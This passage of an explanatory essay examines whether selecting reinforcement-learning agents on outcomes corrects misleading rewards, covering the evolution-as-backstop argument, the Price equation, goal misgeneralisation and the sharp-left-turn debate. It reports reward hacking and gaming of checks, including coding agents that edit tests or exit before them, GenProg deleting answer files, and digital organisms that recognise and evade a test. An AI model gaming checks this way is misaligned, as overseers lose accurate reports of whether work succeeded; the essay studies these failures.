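In the third row, the program relabels places the car happened to reach as its goals, so failed drives also provide successes to learn from. On the route task, these agents did slightly worse than the teacher on the training roads and slightly better on new ones, but they hardly ever managed to overtake.

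The paper emphasises a 27-fold improvement in overtaking on new roads, where the success rate rose from 0.23% to 6.17%. But the student's success rate on the training roads was 93.2%, which shows that removing the dense reward didn't solve the main problem of coping with unfamiliar roads.

The training roads give better evidence about the reward. The teacher reached the goal in 95% of episodes there but completed a full overtaking manoeuvre in only 71%. The student completed the manoeuvre in 93% of episodes, but it had 6.1 collisions per kilometre compared with the teacher's 2.9. None of the five kinds of agent in the reported results imitates the teacher's actions, so the experiment can't show whether passing on the world model alone was better than passing on the policy too.

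This method requires two training runs instead of one for every agent in a population. It makes sense when an agent can learn useful things about its surroundings from the dense reward, but that reward encourages the wrong behaviour. The student must still succeed occasionally by chance, since it is rewarded only for success.

### Revising the reward by hand

In the oldest alternative, people watch the agents and change the reward themselves. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from a dense reward whose weights people had chosen. Each player earned reward for events such as kills and the destruction of enemy buildings, minus the opposing team's average reward. Subtracting that average penalized players for the other side's successes, which Quake's points did not do.

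The developers also changed the game version and the network during months of training without restarting. They used a procedure they called surgery to transfer the existing policy to the new version so that it behaved almost as before. At this scale, training dozens of full agents to compare reward weights would have been extremely expensive.

People can make changes that PBT's mutations can't, such as adding a missing penalty or reversing a sign. They can also object to behaviour that wins for a bad reason. But they can't reliably judge a reward's long-term effects, as the hungry-thirsty study showed. Revising rewards by hand is most useful when each training run takes a lot of compute and the faults are visible to someone watching. An automatic search works better for small adjustments to many weights, whose effects show only over thousands of games.

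## Errors that selection on outcomes leaves in place

Selection by outcomes measures only winning, so unlike a person revising the reward by hand, it keeps agents that win for a bad reason. Some writers still see it as a safeguard, since agents that follow a misleading reward for too long will lose and be eliminated. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, makes this argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

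### The backstop argument

Branwen describes companies, animals and AI systems as pairs of nested learning processes. The outer process is slow but depends on a real result, such as bankruptcy, death or a lost match. The inner process learns much faster from a substitute for that result, which may be wrong. A company can base its decisions on its number of daily users, but it will go bankrupt if those users never bring in enough money. Companies would learn very little from bankruptcy alone, because it gives a single bit of information about billions of decisions, but it does limit how long a company can pursue a bad substitute.

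Branwen's main example from AI is Capture the Flag, where an agent could collect many points for itself while its team loses. Branwen argues that selection by match results would "eventually recover from the mistake" by changing the agent's reward or replacing the agent with a more successful one.

The argument depends on at least five conditions:

- Some agent has a better reward or policy, or mutation can produce one.
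- Copies keep whatever made the original successful.
- The error changes the outcome by enough for selection to detect it.
- The outcome is what the designers want, and agents can't fake it.
- The agents will later work in conditions like those in which they were selected.

Branwen discusses variation, copying and the accuracy of selection. Companies differ and go bankrupt, but they can't copy themselves faithfully, so the best-run company doesn't take over the economy. Branwen assumes that agents can't fake the outcome, calling the outer loss "uncheatable", and says little about what happens when conditions change.

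The Price equation, which Branwen uses to judge when selection can work, puts the first three conditions into numbers:

```
change in the average of z  =  Cov(w, z) / w̄  +  E(w · Δz) / w̄
```

Here z is any trait of an agent, w is the number of copies the agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over the population. The covariance in the first term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the change in the trait between an agent and its copies, through mutation or, in PBT, through further training. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of everything else. If training makes a fault more common, the fault becomes rarer only if selection removes it faster than training adds it.

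Neural networks meet the copying condition much better than companies do, because a program can duplicate them exactly. Whether they meet the variation condition is less certain, since in Capture the Flag no mutation could turn a reward into a penalty. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit, and in humanoid football the harmful teamwork rewards survived six weeks of training.

### Faults that don't change the result

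Suppose that a population of robots delivers parcels in a warehouse, and the outer objective is the share of parcels that arrive before a generous deadline. A dense reward for speed teaches some robots to pass within a few centimetres of people, who jump out of the way. Four in ten robots have this habit. Robots leave copies in proportion to their delivery rate, and in each round a tenth of the robots without the habit learn it, because it raises their inner reward. The Price equation then gives:

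| Delivery rate with the habit | Delivery rate without it | Effect of selection | Effect of learning | Share with the habit after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | +6.0 points | 46.0% |
| 94% | 95% | −0.3 points | +6.0 points | 45.8% |

In the first row, selection has no effect on the habit, and 79% of the robots have it after ten rounds. More deliveries wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the delivery rate more precise, and that rate doesn't include the people who had to jump. In the second row, the habit reduces deliveries somewhat, but selection is far too weak to stop it. PBT usually selects more strongly than this because it overwrites the worst agents. Stronger selection helps in the second case if the program can detect the difference in deliveries, but it doesn't help in the first.

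*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people who ran them. In one, a search designed a system of lenses. Its best design scored twice as well as two kinds of design that earlier work had identified as probably the best possible, but it included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The specification didn't rule this out, so the design wasn't penalized for it. Lehman and colleagues point out that experts often leave such requirements out of a score because the solutions that break them are too absurd to occur to anyone.

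Selection can also miss a fault that rarely affects the outcome. If the warehouse robots' habit causes a failed delivery once in 10,000 trips, a test of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure.

### Outcomes that agents can fake

A program can win a board game without playing it well. In 1997, students on an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, a neural network produced by evolution, often won by making a move extremely far from the rest of the game. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

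A dense reward could have been the better guide here. An agent rewarded for lining up its pieces gains nothing by placing one where it can't form a line. But if that agent had trained in a population selected by wins, the program would have replaced it with a copy of the agent that crashed its opponents. When the outcome measure has a loophole, selection can replace a sound inner reward with a worse one, and accurate copying spreads the worse one faster.

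Lehman and colleagues also describe a case involving GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving its code. Its fitness measure is the number of tests the repaired software passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In other experiments with GenProg, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to every program in the population. Every w in the Price equation is then the same, so selection stops. The researchers found the cause only when they inspected the programs by hand. Changing the tests or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs.

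Some AI agents that write software have found similar loopholes. When rewarded for passing tests, they have learned to end the program before the tests run or to edit the tests, so that the checker records a success for code that doesn't work. Such an agent meets the outer objective as written, so population-based training that selected on that check would copy it.

An outer signal protects against a misguided learner only if the learner can't turn it off. Branwen's essay gives a human parallel, treating pain as a kind of outer loss that corrects people's plans when those plans damage their bodies. The physician Paul Brand tried to build gloves and socks that would warn patients who couldn't feel pain, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, some patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again.

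### Aims that fit only the training conditions

An agent can also win legitimately in training and still have learned something other than the task. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the definition used by *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent acts competently in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

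Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate it with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. With invented numbers:

| Mazes | Cheese in the corner | Success of the corner-seeker | Success of the cheese-seeker |
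|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| New conditions | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and use four quantities:

```
α  =  probability, in training, of a situation in which pursuing the
      wrong goal can cost more than C
β  =  the same probability in later use
C  =  the size of that loss in the true return
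ε  =  how far below the best possible average return a policy may fall
      and still count as a success of training
```

If α is no greater than ε, some policy counts as a success in training but pursues the wrong goal in later use, where it loses more than βC. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on what the learning algorithm learns most easily.

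Selection by outcomes may even favor the wrong mouse. Suppose the corner-seeker navigates slightly better and reaches its target in 98% of mazes, compared with 96% for the cheese-seeker. In training, the corner-seeker gets the cheese in 97% of mazes (0.99 × 98%) and the cheese-seeker in 96%, so the program copies the corner-seeker.

In two-tier training, a selected reward can fail in new conditions, just as a selected policy can. In the game of tags and captures, a capture weight of 5.76 made capturing play earn slightly more than tagging play. Suppose designers use this reward to train a new agent on smaller maps, where tagging play yields 15 tags a game instead of 10. Tagging play now earns 17.88 and capturing play still earns 13.52, so the new agent learns to play for tags. If capturing still wins more games there, the reward is misleading again. Continued selection could correct the error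 by raising the capture weight above its new threshold of 8.67, but the error remains if selection has stopped.

### The dispute over human evolution

The best-known argument about learned aims starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people today don't usually try to have as many as possible, and they invented contraception. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this as a warning about AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes both in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a false belief because its predictions fail, but doesn't correct an aim that matches the intended one in every training case. Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour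 doesn't.

In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that human-level AI probably won't be built the way evolution built the brain. He restricts the comparison to cases where an outer search does most of the design work and people can't understand the result. An outer loop that only adjusts a few settings of a human-written algorithm doesn't count. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves, because these algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take too long to run for a search to test millions of them.

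Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that trains an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. In this analogy, the engineers who write the code play the role of evolution. He still expects difficult problems with learned aims, whether people or a search design the algorithm.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope raises a stronger objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. His premise is that AI developers don't ordinarily train systems the way evolution shaped brains. Evolution worked roughly like an outer optimiser that starts each learner from scratch, lets it learn for billions of steps, makes one small adjustment and then deletes the learner. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and before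 culture nearly all of what it learned was lost at death.

Pope concludes that people's divergence from genetic fitness is no evidence of how a trained AI will behave in new conditions, because a modern person is a new learner raised on different experience, not an ancient person moved to a new environment. On this view, evolution shows only that two separate training runs on different data produce different behaviour, which is unsurprising.

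Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Pope had listed three things a developer would have to do to repeat what happened in human evolution: deliberately build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz argues that a system can go wrong without meeting these conditions if the outer process fails to control the inner learner, even if nobody built that learner deliberately or made it a billion times stronger. He adds that if behaviour depends on each learner's own training data, the risk remains, because developers keep training new systems on new data.

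In his reply on the same page, Pope says that the conditions describe only a repeat of the evolutionary mechanism, and that AI might go wrong in other ways. Mowshowitz still thinks that a similar outcome can be evidence even when the mechanisms differ. He argues that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI.

Byrnes's later review agrees that evolution is a poor comparison but criticises Pope for other omissions. Pope attributes humanity's rapid progress to people passing on knowledge, whereas Byrnes thinks it also requires them to select good ideas and build on them. Byrnes replaces the analogy with a story about a designer called Ev who, as *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises it, sets up the starting conditions for humanity and then stays away for 100,000 years. The story shifts attention from generations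 to supervision, because a learner without continuous, meaningful feedback has more room to develop in unexpected ways.

### How far two-tier training fits Pope's description

Pope's account of ordinary practice doesn't cover the methods in which an outer process selects rewards. These resemble evolution to different degrees:

| | Human evolution, as Pope describes it | A new agent for every reward (AutoRL navigation) | PBT in Capture the Flag |
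|---|---|---|---|
| Outer process selects among learning processes | yes | yes | yes |
| Each learner starts from scratch | yes, except for culture | yes | no, copies inherit trained networks |
| Learning before selection acts | 1.2 billion brain updates | 5 million steps of experience | about 4.5 million steps of experience |
| Designer of the learning algorithm | evolution | people | people |
| Outer process can replace a learner during training | no | no | yes |

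AutoRL and Eureka fit Pope's description best, but their ratios are still far below his. Their agents take millions of steps and make even fewer updates, because a network usually learns from many steps in each update. PBT fits less well because it keeps what its agents have learned and intervenes throughout training.

Both methods adjust a reward within a learning algorithm that people wrote, so neither fits the analogy that Byrnes rejected. Oh and colleagues' search for learning rules comes closer. When Byrnes wrote his first essay, he knew of no automated search for learning algorithms that had produced state-of-the-art results. Their search has since produced such results, although people still designed the search and the networks.

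Pope's distinction between new learners and changed surroundings is useful for both methods. When designers use a selected reward to train a new agent in a new environment, they do what he says evolution did, and the result may differ for the reasons he gives. The reward may also suit only the learning algorithm used in the search. But a trained agent that stops learning and is then deployed in a new environment is a single system in changed surroundings. By Pope's argument, evolution is a poor guide to that case, and experiments such as those with the mouse are more relevant.

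PBT agents learn from a series of different rewards. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, researchers know comparatively little about how training on a sequence of different goals affects behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The paper tests agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether the procedure predicts their behaviour.

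### Tests that selection doesn't use

The simplest remedy is to hold back some outcome tests and never use them to choose what to copy. The matches between people and the Capture the Flag agents served this purpose. A held-out test can reveal a loophole or a wrongly learned goal if its conditions differ from those in training, but it won't reveal a fault in a checker that training also uses.

A test also stops being an independent check once it decides which agents survive. Charles Ofria, one of Lehman's co-authors, found this when he tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop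 copying when they received them.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Five independent tests would cut that chance to about 3%, but selection could then favour organisms that performed the tasks less often. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing organisms that copied themselves faster than their ancestors. Selection alone was enough to produce this behaviour, and nothing suggests that the organisms intended to deceive him.

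### Varying the environment

More varied training can separate the intended goal from a convenient substitute. In another account from Lehman and colleagues, researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. Some of the best networks ignored nearly all their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had just happened. Having found this pattern, the researchers were able to fix the problem by putting the objects in random order.

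Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method that doesn't require designers to know the pattern in advance. It uses regret, which is how far a policy's return in an environment falls short of the best possible return there. An adversary keeps choosing training environments in which the agent has high regret. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 over the ordinary training mazes. If the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner every time, the mouse's regret rises to 1, and it has to learn to look for the cheese.

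An adversary that only minimised the agent's return could choose mazes in which no mouse can reach the cheese. The agent would learn nothing from these mazes. Its regret in them would be zero, so an adversary trained to maximise regret would gain nothing by choosing them.

In theory, if the agent can see which environment it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available environments. Actual training only approximates this. In gridworld experiments, agents trained on a fixed random mixture learned the wrong goal, while those trained by regret-based methods did so less often. The more advanced methods did better, but none always prevented this.

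The result also assumes that designers can create situations that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward is correct in those situations. The method therefore addresses wrongly learned aims but not a faulty outcome measure. Even with an adversary, a crashed opponent would still have counted as a win in the tic-tac-toe tournament.

### Using several outcome measures

A second measure can expose a fault that the first one misses, but only if the designers think to include it. For example, the warehouse could count how often a robot passes too close to a person. If the designers subtract close passes from the delivery score, they have to decide how many deliveries a close pass is worth, so the problem of choosing reward weights returns at the outer level. A fixed limit avoids part of this problem. The program could exclude any robot with more than one close pass per 1,000 trips, then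 select by deliveries among the rest.

Extra measures help little if the same trick satisfies all of them. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and Lehman and colleagues describe what happened with two measures in turn:

| Fitness measure | What sometimes evolved |
|---|---|
| Greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity | a tall tower that didn't move |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung its foot into the air |

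Combining the two measures probably wouldn't have helped, because a heavy head on a long pole also starts with a high centre of gravity. Measuring how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting point would have given both creatures low scores, but that measure is easy to suggest only after seeing how the creatures exploited the other two.

Games suit all these remedies unusually well, because the rules decide who won. Pope makes this point in his reply to Mowshowitz, adding that developers also test agents against a variety of opponents, so an agent can't look strong merely by beating a weak one. He writes that most important fields have no reliable and convenient procedure for determining which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies is better. Scores in these fields eventually stop tracking quality as a system learns to raise them. Selecting a population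 on such a score reproduces at the outer level the problem that selection was meant to solve at the inner level.
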